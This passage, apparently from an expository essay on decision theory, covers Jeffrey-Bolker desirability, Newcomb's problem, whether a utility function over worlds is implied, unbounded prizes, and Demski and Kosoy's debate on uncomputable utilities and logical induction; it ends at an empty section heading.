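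Often experience makes something more or less likely without settling it. Suppose the guest glimpses a coat that looks like Bob's, and the probability that he is going rises from 0.25 to 0.6. Jeffrey worked out how to revise other beliefs in such cases, and the philosopher Richard Bradley extended the method to desirabilities. If exactly one of the events $E_1,\dots,E_n$ is true, and the experience directly affects only how likely each of them is, then

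$$V'(A)=\sum_i P'(E_i\mid A)\,V(A\wedge E_i).$$

If the invitation is no evidence about Bob, it is now worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.4, so the guest still wants to be invited, but only slightly. If the probability of Bob's going had risen to 1, the formula would have given −2, like the simpler rule.

Bradley also allowed for experiences that change what the agent likes. An experience may change the desirability of each $E_i$ without changing how much better or worse $A$ would make it. We then have to add the change:

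$$V'(A)=\sum_i P'(E_i\mid A)\,\bigl[V(A\wedge E_i)+V'(E_i)-V(E_i)\bigr].$$

For example, the guest might realise that Bob isn't so bad, and that a party with him would be worth 1 instead of −2. If the probability that Bob comes is still 0.6, the invitation is now worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. So the theory can represent someone like Dewey's job applicant, who leaves the shop caring more about style than when he came in, without assuming a fixed set of basic desires from which everything else follows. It doesn't determine whether he should care more about style.

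### Preferences don't settle beliefs

Usually, more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities fits an agent's preferences. Suppose exactly one of A and B is true. One agent thinks they are equally likely, and assigns a desirability of 1 to A and −1 to B. It doesn't care how either comes about, so every event that implies A is worth 1, and every event that implies B is worth −1. A second agent assigns A a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and assigns B a desirability of −2. These agents disagree about how likely A is, but they rank all events in the same order.

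To see why, start from Bolker's general result, which states when two pairs of functions represent the same preferences. The new functions must have the form

$$N'=aN+bP,\qquad P'=cN+dP,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad V'=\frac{aV+b}{cV+d}.$$

The constants must meet three conditions. To preserve the ranking, $ad-bc$ must be positive. To make the new probabilities add up to 1, $cN(T)+d$ must equal 1. And to make every event's new probability positive, $cV(X)+d$ must be positive for every event $X$.

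For the first agent, $V(T)$ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so $N(T)=0$ and $d=1$. If we keep the new baseline at zero too, then $b=0$, and the formulas reduce to

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,[1+cV(X)],\qquad V'(X)=\frac{aV(X)}{1+cV(X)}.$$

With $a=1$ and $c=\tfrac12$, the new probability of A is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and that of B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The new desirabilities are 1/1.5 = 2/3 and −1/0.5 = −2, which are the second agent's numbers. We can check that the two agents rank a mixed event the same way. The event occurs if either B is true, or A is true and a fair coin lands heads. The first agent values it at (0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.75 = −1/3. The second values it at (0.375 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2) / 0.625 = −0.4. Both rank it below the baseline and above B.

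The value 0.75 depends on the choice of $c$, which in this example can be any number strictly between −1 and 1. The new probability of A is $(1+c)/2$, so it can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, and we can't infer from the agent's preferences how likely it thinks A is. We can infer the relative probability of two events that it finds equally welcome, because $1+cV$ is the same for both and their relative probability doesn't change. The impartiality test compares events of this kind.

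The change with $c=\tfrac12$ can't be made if some event has a desirability of −2 or less, since that event would get a zero or negative probability. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, every nonzero value of $c$ gives some event a zero or negative probability. The probabilities are then unique, and the desirabilities are unique up to scale and zero point, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If desirabilities are unlimited in only one direction, some nonzero values of $c$ are still possible. With $c=\tfrac12$ and $a=1$, for example, desirabilities with no upper limit become ones that are always below 2. So Broome warns against assuming that an agent with such a scale finds anything extraordinarily desirable.

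It is unclear how much the case with no limits helps. Most decision theories rule out unlimited utilities, because one could combine ever larger prizes into a gamble of infinite value, as in the St Petersburg game. Jeffrey's theory can allow them because its agents don't make up gambles with probabilities of their own choosing. But Broome could find no intuitive description of the preferences that would make an agent's desirabilities unlimited in both directions, and Joyce thinks no rational agent has such preferences.

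Other theories get unique probabilities by requiring agents to have more preferences. Agents must rank gambles such as "fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads, rain if it lands tails", though no coin can control the weather. Jeffrey thought avoiding such gambles was his theory's main advantage. Joyce is even more critical of the other theories' assumptions. Peter Fishburn's theory, for instance, requires acts that can make up for any difference in circumstances. One such act would have to leave a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity.

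Joyce's own solution is to give the agent a second ranking, of events by how confident it is in them, instead of deriving beliefs from preferences. He points out that a Buddhist who has extinguished every desire can still think some things likelier than others. The second ranking has its own axioms, and further conditions connect it to the first. For example, suppose X is at least as welcome as Y, and both are worse than Z. If "X or Z" is worse than "Y or Z", the agent must be more confident in X than in Y, because X must carry more weight against Z than Y does. Joyce then obtains a unique probability, along with a desirability function that fits both rankings. In the example of A and B, it is enough to know that the agent thinks they are equally likely, since that makes $c$ zero.

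A separate ranking is also needed to keep the agent's beliefs consistent. Without it, an agent with limited desirabilities could satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and be more confident in X than in Y while also being more confident in "not X" than in "not Y", which no probability allows. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) makes the related complaint that the theorems in all theories of this type don't guarantee that a probability constructed from preferences matches what the agent believes. Non-uniqueness is therefore a serious problem for defining belief in terms of preference, but a much smaller one if we take the agent to have beliefs independently of its preferences.

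### Newcomb's problem

Hans, another of Schwarz's characters, is convinced that there is a ghost in his attic and worries that it will keep him awake. He would welcome the news that there is a quiet ghost, because he thinks the alternative is almost certainly a noisy one. But if he had full control over his attic, he would choose to have no ghost at all. Desirability measures what Hans would like to hear, which can differ from what he would choose to bring about.

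The difference matters most in Newcomb's problem. There are two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box, or you can take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if they predicted you would take both. If desirability is proportional to money, the averaging rule gives

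$$V(\text{one box})=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 0=990{,}000,$$

$$V(\text{both boxes})=0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000.$$

In the first edition of his book, Jeffrey advised agents to choose the act with the highest desirability, which here means taking one box. But the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Taking one box gives you excellent news about what is in it but doesn't affect what is in it.

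Most philosophers who write about the problem take this to be a mistake in Jeffrey's rule, though a few defend taking one box. The problem also arises in more realistic cases. Broome considers a version, due to David Lewis, in which you and your twin each choose to act nicely or nastily. If you both act nicely, you get 5 each. If you both act nastily, you get 1 each. If only one of you acts nastily, that person gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that your twin will choose as you do. The desirability of acting nicely is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of acting nastily is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet whatever your twin does, you gain by acting nastily. A selfish worker deciding whether to join a union faces much the same problem, if other workers think alike and non-members get the benefits without paying dues.

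Broome responds by treating Jeffrey's theory as a theory of value and leaving decisions to another theory. It would be better for you, in a natural sense, if you acted nicely, since you would then probably be in a world where your twin did too. You would be right to be pleased to learn that you had acted nicely. This seems a reasonable use of the theory, but someone deciding what to do needs something more.

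Joyce supplies it while keeping most of what Jeffrey did. On his view, one should evaluate each act on the supposition that one performs it, and the dispute is about what kind of supposition to use. He writes $P(X\,\|\,C)$ for the probability of $X$ on the supposition that $C$. It must be a proper probability, it must make $C$ certain, and it must make $X$ at least as likely as "C and X" was before. The desirability of $X$ on the supposition that $C$ is then

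$$V(X\,\|\,C)=\sum_{\omega}\frac{P(\omega\wedge X\,\|\,C)}{P(X\,\|\,C)}\,V(\omega),$$

where the $\omega$ are the most specific events under consideration. The agent should choose an act $A$ for which $V(A\,\|\,A)$ is highest.

If supposing an act means treating it as something one has learned, this is Jeffrey's original rule. A causal decision theorist instead asks what would happen if one performed the act, and leaves unchanged everything the act wouldn't affect. The standard way to do this is called imaging. *Decision and foreknowledge* explains it as a function that gives, for each world, the act's causal tendency to bring about any other. In Newcomb's problem, no act has any tendency to move the million. If you think there is a probability $q$ that it is in the box, then on either supposition it still is, and

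$$V(\text{one box}\,\|\,\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,q,$$

$$V(\text{both boxes}\,\|\,\text{both boxes})=1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000.$$

Taking both boxes is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of $q$.

Joyce proved a representation theorem for this theory in 1999, as Bolker had for Jeffrey's. The agent must rank events by both confidence and preference under each supposition, and these rankings must satisfy the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms and the axioms for confidence. Supposing something the agent is already certain of must not change the rankings. Further axioms connect rankings under different suppositions, so that the agent can compare A supposing A with B supposing B. Together the axioms yield a unique probability for each supposition, and desirabilities that are unique up to scale and zero point. Since the theorem covers both ways of supposing, Joyce concludes that causal decision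 theorists and their opponents have the same account of value. In his words, "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective".

One of Joyce's axioms requires that the agent's desire for each of the most specific events stay the same whatever the agent supposes. For example, "I take both boxes and the million is there" is worth 1,001,000 on any supposition. So the causal theory needs some events detailed enough that supposing an act doesn't change their value. This brings it closer to Savage's theory, which is a drawback for someone who wants to avoid outcomes. In a particular choice, these events can be combinations of an act and a state, so the agent still doesn't have to consider complete worlds.

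Jeffrey later argued that Newcomb problems aren't real decisions, because people in them can't see their choices as free causes of what happens. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that people who are deliberating have unusually good evidence about what they are about to do, because their beliefs about it are so closely connected to its immediate causes. They can outweigh any earlier evidence of a correlation by making up their minds. If so, people in Newcomb problems do face a genuine choice, and Jeffrey's original rule gives the wrong answer to them.

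### Where terminal values fit

Nothing in Jeffrey's theory corresponds to the reward in the Bellman equation. That equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it, so if there are no rewards, values are bounded and the future is discounted, every state is worth zero. Jeffrey's averaging rule relates the desirability of an event to the desirabilities of the different ways it might be true. Some of these involve its effects, as when spinach makes someone healthier. Others involve its parts, like the view on a hike, or things for which it is only evidence, like what your twin will do. They all enter the average in the same way, without a discount. So someone who believes that people value everything only for what it leads to can write down a full set of desirabilities, with some events much better than others, and satisfy every axiom.

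The theory doesn't support their belief either. Suppose someone has a headache and is looking for work. They value relief and a job together at 10, a job alone at 6, relief alone at 4, and neither at 0. A person who wants both things for their own sake could have these values, but so could a person who wants relief so that they can garden and a job for the wages. We could try to find out which by dividing the events further and asking how much relief is worth without gardening. If it is worth nothing, we can ask the same question about gardening. On Bolker's assumption there is always a more detailed event to ask about, and the axioms don't imply that we will ever reach something whose value doesn't depend on something else.

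An agent in this theory can also want something for no further reason. Some events can have values that don't depend on the agent's beliefs about probabilities, although Broome suggests that none do. If an agent assigns 1 to A and to every more specific event that implies A, it will value A at 1 whatever it comes to believe about how A will happen. Schwarz uses such uniform events to represent what an agent ultimately cares about. Another agent could have no uniform events, so that every event, however detailed, has better and worse versions. Whether or not a utility function can be constructed for that agent, it could still want its headache to go away for no further reason, while also caring about everything else that might be true at the time.

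## Does a utility function come back through the mathematics?

One could object that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory only hides a utility function. If desirabilities are averages, they must be averages of something, and a utility function over worlds is the obvious candidate. The objection is largely right as mathematics, because for any agent that satisfies Bolker's axioms, one can construct a function on world-like points whose averages are the agent's desirabilities. But the existence of this function does not show that it explains the agent's preferences.

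### Building the function

Bolker's $N$ is the probability of an event multiplied by its desirability. Unlike desirability, $N$ adds up over mutually exclusive events. Broome thinks it is best regarded as a "convenient construction". Probability is like the volume of a piece of rock and $N$ is like its mass, both of which add up across pieces. Desirability is $N$ divided by probability, so it is like the piece's average density, which is mass divided by volume. A utility function would be like the density at each point.

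So far there are events but no points. In the 1930s, Marshall Stone showed how to build points out of events. A point is a complete and consistent list of events that occur. For every event $A$, the list contains either $A$ or $\neg A$, but not both. If it contains $A$, it contains every event that $A$ implies, and if it contains both $A$ and $B$, it contains $A\wedge B$. Each event then corresponds to the set of points whose lists contain it, and by Stone's theorem different events correspond to different sets. The points are much like worlds, except that a point specifies only which of the agent's events occur.

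The next step is to give each of these sets the probability of its event, then extend the probabilities to more complicated sets of points. *On the foundations of logic and probability, II. Modal probability spaces* (2026) states a version of this result for the sentences of classical logic. The resulting probability is countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of mutually exclusive sets add up even over an infinite list. *Measure and integration on Boolean algebras of regular open subsets* (2017) uses Stone's points to represent an agent's beliefs even when the original probabilities add up only over finite lists.

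The last step is the Radon-Nikodym theorem. For the rock, it means that if the total mass is finite and no part without volume has any mass, then one can assign a density to each point so that the densities account for the mass of every piece. For the agent, it requires that $P$ and $N$ are both countably additive on the sets of points, that $N$ is finite, and that $N$ is zero for every set with probability zero. There is then a function $u$ on the points such that

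$$V(A)=\frac{1}{P(A)}\int_A u\,dP.$$

The integral adds up the values of $u$ over the points in $A$, weighted by probability, so the desirability of $A$ is the average of $u$ given that $A$ occurs. For given $P$ and $N$, any two such functions agree except on a set of points with probability zero.

### A pointer on a scale

Suppose a pointer will stop somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and an agent hopes for a high reading. The events are unions of finitely many intervals, each including its lower end but not its upper. The probability of an event is its total length, and the desirability of a single interval is its midpoint. The averaging rule then gives the desirability of a union of separate intervals. For example, "below 0.2 or at least 0.6" has desirability (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) / 0.6, or about 0.57.

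For the interval from $a$ to $b$, $N$ is $(b-a)(a+b)/2$. That is also the integral of $x$ from $a$ to $b$, so $u(x)=x$ is a utility function for this agent. We can see how it relates to the desirabilities by taking narrower and narrower events around 0.3:

| the pointer stops between | probability | desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.28 and 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.299 and 0.303 | 0.004 | 0.301 |

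The desirabilities approach 0.3, but "the pointer stops at exactly 0.3" isn't an event, because every interval has some length. If we changed $u(0.3)$ to a million, no event's desirability would change. We could do the same at every fraction on the scale, since all the fractions together have a total length of zero. So we learn nothing about the agent from the value of $u$ at a single reading unless we also know its values nearby.

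Stone's construction also produces two points for the reading 0.3. One contains every interval that starts at 0.3, and the other contains every interval that ends there, although no reading lies in all of those ending intervals. Bolker's theorem needs a larger collection of events, including infinite unions. For that collection, the proof that points exist uses the axiom of choice and doesn't describe any of them. Each point has probability zero, because one can divide any event into parts as improbable as one likes.

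A second agent shows why countable additivity matters. Its events and probabilities are the same, but $N$ is 1 for any event that includes every reading from 0 up to some positive number, and 0 for any other event. The interval from 0 to 0.1 is worth 10, the rest of the scale is worth 0, and the whole scale is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. These values obey the averaging rule, yet no utility function fits them. The average of $u$ would have to be 0 on every interval that starts above 0, so $u$ would have to be 0 almost everywhere, and then the whole scale would be worth 0 instead of 1.

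The intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on divide up the whole scale except the reading 0. $N$ is 0 for each of them and 1 for the whole scale, so it isn't countably additive. Bolker's continuity axiom rules this agent out, because the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1 and so on grow towards the whole scale while their desirability stays at 0.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states Bolker's theorem with a probability that is only finitely additive. That is enough for a utility function if desirabilities are bounded above and below, because $N$ is then never more than a fixed multiple of $P$. Without such bounds, one needs the stronger condition. If an agent satisfies all of Bolker's axioms, there is always a probability space and a utility function that fit its desirabilities. Kosoy wrote in her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*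 that desirabilities needn't come from an actual probability space and utility function as long as they satisfy the axioms. This is true of the second agent if we drop continuity from the axioms.

### Basis or bookkeeping?

A defender of utility functions can say that $u$ was the basis of the agent's preferences all along. When the first agent learns that the pointer has stopped in the upper half of the scale, the desirability of "below 0.6" rises from 0.3 to 0.55, but $u$ stays the same for every reading that is still possible. So $u$ seems to represent what the agent wants, while desirabilities combine this with what it believes. Demski himself later wrote of an "underlying function on worlds" that would justify an agent's expectations about events.

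On the other reading, $u$ is only another way to represent the desirabilities. We derived it from them, and the agent can compare any two events without it. The points also depend on which events the agent considers. If the agent starts to care whether a light is on when the pointer stops, each old point splits into several new ones. The agent would find the values of $u$ at these new points by asking how much it likes various events involving the light.

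Preferences alone also don't determine $u$. By Bolker's uniqueness result, we can describe the first agent as thinking that high readings are more likely, with a probability density of $x+0.5$ at the reading $x$, and as having the utility function $x/(x+0.5)$. An event that was worth $v$ is now worth $v/(v+0.5)$, so the ranking of events is the same. But the utility of the reading 0.5 was halfway between the utilities of the worst and best readings, and it is now three quarters of the way up. To choose between the two descriptions, we need to know what the agent believes, as Joyce proposed.

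The foundations of probability involve a similar choice between starting with points and starting with events, and we can calculate probabilities without deciding which is more fundamental. Most textbooks follow Andrei Kolmogorov in starting with a space of points and defining events as sets of them. But in *Complete metric Boolean Algebras*, a 1948 paper that Jeffrey translated into English, Kolmogorov (1995) worked with algebras of events. Primas, in *Basic elements and problems of probability theory*, presents the algebra as the traditional starting point and the space of points as a way of realising it with sets.

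The argument from learning is the best reason to treat $u$ as the basis, but detailed events could serve as the basis nearly as well. The desirability of "between 0.55 and 0.56" can't move outside that range, whatever the agent learns about the pointer. So it seems better to think of $u$ as a summary of what the agent's preferences would be if it kept dividing events forever. The objection does show that someone who satisfies all of Bolker's axioms can't claim that no utility function fits their preferences, only that they never use one.

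Even if $u$ is the basis, it doesn't show what has terminal value. The agent may like high readings for their own sake, or because a higher reading pays for a better dinner, and $u(x)=x$ fits both. $u$ also doesn't have to depend only on the outcomes that textbooks usually list. Bradley and Orri Stefánsson extended Jeffrey's theory to events about what would have happened. In their version, someone can make Allais's choices because they care about the sure prize they could have had, and still maximise desirability. They found that a desirability function is a standard expected utility function only under further conditions, which imply principles about belief that they consider highly implausible.

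### Prizes that grow without limit

The function $u$ can be unbounded. Suppose a third agent likes low readings, and $u(x)=1/\sqrt{x}$. The whole scale has desirability 2, the interval from 0 to 0.01 has desirability 20, and the interval from 0 to 0.0001 has desirability 200. Desirabilities have no upper limit, but each event's desirability is finite. If $u(x)$ were $1/x$, the average over the whole scale would be infinite, which Bolker's averaging axiom rules out. If $A$ were infinitely desirable and $B$ only finitely so, $A\vee B$ would also be infinitely desirable, but the axiom requires it to be worse than $A$.

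In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 dollars if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. For a player who values every dollar equally, the expected utility is

$$\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac14\times 4+\tfrac18\times 8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots,$$

which is infinite. So it seems that the player should give up any sum of money for a single game. In the Moscow game, which Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, describes, every prize is a dollar higher. It is obviously better, but its expected utility is also infinite.

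Jeffrey answered that anyone who offers the game is a liar, "for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". If the government printed the money, inflation would make the largest prizes worth much less. But the theory is about what agents believe, and some agent might believe the offer. Hájek points out that even a one in a trillion chance that the offer is genuine makes its expected value infinite, since a trillionth of infinity is still infinite. One could instead require that all desirabilities have limits. But in Jeffrey's theory, preferences would then never determine a unique probability, and Hájek finds it implausible that rationality requires such limits.

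Hájek concludes that Jeffrey's theory restricts probabilities and desirabilities jointly. The prizes can keep doubling in value for an agent only if the agent gives playing the game probability zero, and the agent doesn't rank events with probability zero.

For example, the agent with $u(x)=1/\sqrt{x}$ values the news that the reading is below $1/4^n$ at $2\times 2^n$. With the ordinary pointer, that news has a probability of only $1/4^n$, so the average stays finite. Suppose someone claims to have a machine that tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes $n$ tosses, makes the pointer stop at random somewhere below $1/4^n$. If the agent cares only about the reading, using the machine would have infinite desirability. The agent must therefore be certain that nobody will ever use such a machine.

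So Jeffrey's theory excludes the problem without solving it. An agent that takes the machine seriously breaks the axioms, and the theory can't guide its choices. Hájek suggests that the exclusion may still be reasonable, because an agent with infinite desirabilities would be indifferent between the game and a one in a trillion chance of playing it. It would pay a million dollars for either, so the seller could keep reducing the chance and the agent would still pay the same price.

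*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives a more persuasive reason to exclude such preferences. Lin, who values every dollar equally, has a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same prizes, and to add 100 dollars. The ride costs only 50 dollars, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won 16 dollars. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won.

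Lin violates an infinite version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Whatever either ticket wins, she would rather have the other. Russell and Isaacs argue that people who accept the ordinary principle because it prevents foreseeable losses should accept the infinite one too. They also show that more exotic numbers wouldn't help Lin. Her ticket is better than every finite sum, so its value can't be finite. But it always pays a finite sum, so it must be worth less than anything better than every finite sum, which rules out infinite values too.

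According to this argument, the problem lies in Lin's preferences. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent with the pointer can keep its unlimited liking for low readings as long as it is certain that nobody will use the machine. Hájek thinks it odd for an agent's opinions about a coin to depend on the prizes. Whether somebody could build the machine is an engineering question, and it's strange that the agent can answer it by considering how much it likes low readings.

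## Can an agent act on expectations it could never compute from worlds?

If an agent satisfies Bolker's axioms, some utility function on world-like points fits its preferences, but that function may not be computable. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski used a problem about a button to show that this can happen even with very simple preferences. Reductive utility requires a program that computes the utility of any world, and he thought an agent could manage perfectly well without one.

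### An endless record of days

You get 10 for pressing a button on some day and −10 for never pressing it. The day doesn't matter, so you lose nothing by waiting until tomorrow, as long as you don't do that every day.

We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day you press and a 0 on every other day. A program that computes the utility of a history can look up any day, but it must eventually stop and give an answer within whatever margin of error we ask for. The obvious program reads the days in order and outputs 10 when it finds a 1, so it never stops if you never press.

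No cleverer program would work either. Suppose one did, and we gave it the string of zeros and asked for an answer within 1 of the truth. It would have to stop with an answer between −11 and −9. By then it would have read only finitely many days, say none later than day 1,000. If we then gave it a string whose only 1 is on day 1,001, it would read the same zeros and give the same answer, but the right answer would be 10.

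The same reasoning shows that any computable utility must be continuous. This means that for any history and any margin, there is a day after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. The button problem fails this test at the string of zeros, because a press would add 20 however late it came. Discounting would fix this. If a press on day $n$ were worth $-10+20\times0.9^n$, then after 72 days without one, no later press could add more than about 0.01, and the program could stop and output −10. (Continuity isn't sufficient for computability. A utility that gave every history the same uncomputable number would be continuous.)

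Many ordinary wishes have the same form as the button problem, so requiring utilities to be computable would rule them out too. A person might want their language never to die out, or a lost manuscript to turn up one day. No one could tell from any finite stretch of history that the first wish had come true or that the second had failed.

One could also describe the histories differently. If the only worlds are "pressed on some day" and "never pressed", computing their utilities is trivial, but an agent that sees one day at a time can't look up which of these worlds it is in. Or one could keep the days and add a digit at the front, 1 if a press ever comes and 0 if not, so that a program could read the utility off the first digit. Demski replied that this creates a string that describes no history, a 1 followed by endless zeros, and that no program could detect the mistake by reading finitely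 many digits.

### Updating one day at a time

Demski's own answer was that the agent doesn't need to evaluate complete histories. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button and $1/2^{n+1}$ to pressing it first on day $n$, so 1/4 to day 1, 1/8 to day 2 and so on. After $n$ days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of $1/2^{n+1}$, compared with 1/2 for never pressing. The chance that the agent will ever press is therefore

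$$\frac{1/2^{n+1}}{1/2^{n+1}+1/2}=\frac{1}{1+2^n},$$

and its expected utility is 20 times this chance, minus 10.

| days without a press | chance of ever pressing | expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Each update takes a little arithmetic, and the numbers satisfy Jeffrey's averaging rule. At the start, pressing on day 1 has a probability of 1/4 and is worth 10, while not pressing has a probability of 3/4 and is worth −3.3, so the weighted average is 0. The agent can use these numbers to choose. It presses at once because pressing today is worth more than waiting.

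The agent's expectations here are still averages of a utility function over histories, but the agent uses only the averages. Demski warned that with a more complicated prior, even the expectations could be very hard to compute.

### A random program presses the button

In her review of Demski's essay, Kosoy asked how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expectations an agent needs are computable. She gave an example where the expectations aren't computable. Someone writes a computer program by flipping a fair coin for each digit until the program is complete. A machine then runs the program and presses the button on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps.

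A computer can easily simulate this. It can also calculate the probability of a press by day 1,000, because a program can read only finitely many digits in 1,000 steps and the computer can check all the possibilities. But the probability that a press ever happens is the probability that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, and no computer can calculate it.

To see why, suppose we could calculate the constant as precisely as we liked, and wanted to know whether a particular 20-digit program halts. The coin produces that program with probability $1/2^{20}$. We could run all programs side by side, adding up the probabilities of those that halt, until the total was less than $1/2^{20}$ below the constant. If our program hadn't halted by then, it never would, because halting later would push the total above the constant. We could do this for any program, but Alan Turing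 proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs halt.

This can leave an agent unable to make a simple choice. Suppose that, before the program starts, someone offers to press the button straight away for a fee of 8. Accepting is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the agent should accept if the chance that the program halts is below 0.6. The agent can run programs side by side and watch the total rise. If the total passes 0.6, the agent knows it should refuse. But if the true chance is below 0.6, the total will never reach 0.6, and the agent may wait forever without learning that it should have accepted. No method gives the right answer for every possible fee.

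So whether valuing events directly makes uncomputable preferences manageable depends on what the agent believes. Kosoy also doubted that we need such preferences at all. She thought it was often better to understand the simplest interesting case thoroughly before generalising, and that nobody yet understood rational agents with computable utilities that well. She added that an agent with a discontinuous utility may have no best plan. Demski answered that he wanted to cover every preference a rational agent could have, so as not to exclude any that people have. The person who wants their language never to die out seems to have a discontinuous utility, but perhaps they care much less about whether anyone speaks it in a billion years, in which case a continuous utility could represent their wish.

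### Prices instead of a function

The view Demski preferred doesn't require exact expectations. It relies on logical induction, a way of handling uncertainty about mathematics. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) pointed out that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly put the probability that it is a 7 at 10%.

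Their algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a share costs 70 cents, the algorithm currently gives that sentence a probability of 70%. New proofs come in every day, and the algorithm sets new prices. The traders are programs that compute what to buy and sell from the prices. Each trader's running time can grow from day to day, but no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

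A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, where an outcome counts as possible at each stage if the proofs so far haven't ruled it out. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 20. By the end of day 19 the trader has spent $9.50, which is the most it could lose. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever. The algorithm produces prices that no trader of this kind can exploit.

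The traders' orders also have to change smoothly with the prices. Otherwise, some sentences might have no price that satisfies the traders. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, traders would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. If their orders change smoothly, they shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, and at some price in between they do neither.

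*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same algorithm, explains why prices like these should be sensible. If the prices don't reflect a mathematical pattern that can be spotted efficiently, a trader can make money from it, so the prices have to come to reflect the pattern.

The prices also give an estimate of the expected value of an unknown quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, found by averaging the prices of "X is greater than 0", "X is greater than 1/4", "X is greater than 1/2" and "X is greater than 3/4". If these are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.55. Finer divisions give better estimates. Demski proposed treating utility as this kind of quantity, without an underlying utility function. On his view, an agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as they aren't too easy to exploit.

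It's less obvious what a share in utility pays. Demski suggested that it might pay out gradually as rewards arrive, or never pay anything, in which case traders would value it as people value collectors' items. Even then, its price would have to settle, because if it kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. But without any payments, nothing determines where the price settles, just as nothing fixes the values in an endless chain of means without rewards.

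Demski only sketched this proposal. Kosoy thought he still had to show that logical induction could solve the problems he wanted it to solve.

### Waiting forever

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of every sentence eventually settles, and that the settled prices are consistent probabilities. The algorithm also learns many patterns long before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. By day $n$, the algorithm will come to give a high probability to the program's output on the $n$th input being one of these, even if running the program on that input would take far longer.

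These guarantees apply only in the long run, which may be very long. If we replaced every price on day 23 with zero, the market would still meet the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm impractical and noted that it doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

The algorithm can also be permanently wrong about whether something will ever happen. If a program never halts but the axioms can't prove this, the price of "the program halts on some day" settles above zero. The algorithm does learn not to expect the program to halt soon. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "the program halts within $f(n)$ steps" approaches zero.

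An agent that trusts these prices might never press its button. Suppose pressing is worth 5 now but 10 once a certain program has halted, and never pressing is still worth −10. If the price of "the program halts" settles at 0.9, waiting for it to halt is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so the agent waits. If the program never halts and the axioms can't prove this, none of the guarantees forces the price below 0.75, where pressing now would be better. The agent then never presses and gets −10, although it kept expecting about 8.

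Demski accepted that an agent based on logical induction could put something off forever when waiting has a real benefit. He thought the agent could coherently believe it would eventually stop waiting, just as it's consistent to suppose there are numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In some models of arithmetic with such numbers, the agent does stop waiting, after a number of steps equal to one of them. The agent has examined the question as well as it can and got it wrong. Demski added that we might strongly object if we had built the agent, and that it would need some kind of feedback to correct the mistake.

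Such an agent isn't quite a Jeffrey-Bolker agent. In the long run, it gives zero probability to the program halting by any particular day but 0.9 to the program halting on some day. Bolker's axioms rule this out, since they imply that the probability of the program halting by day $n$ approaches the probability of it halting at all as $n$ grows. So by moving to logical induction, Demski gave up one of the conditions that guarantee a utility function on points.

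### Agents with preferences over histories

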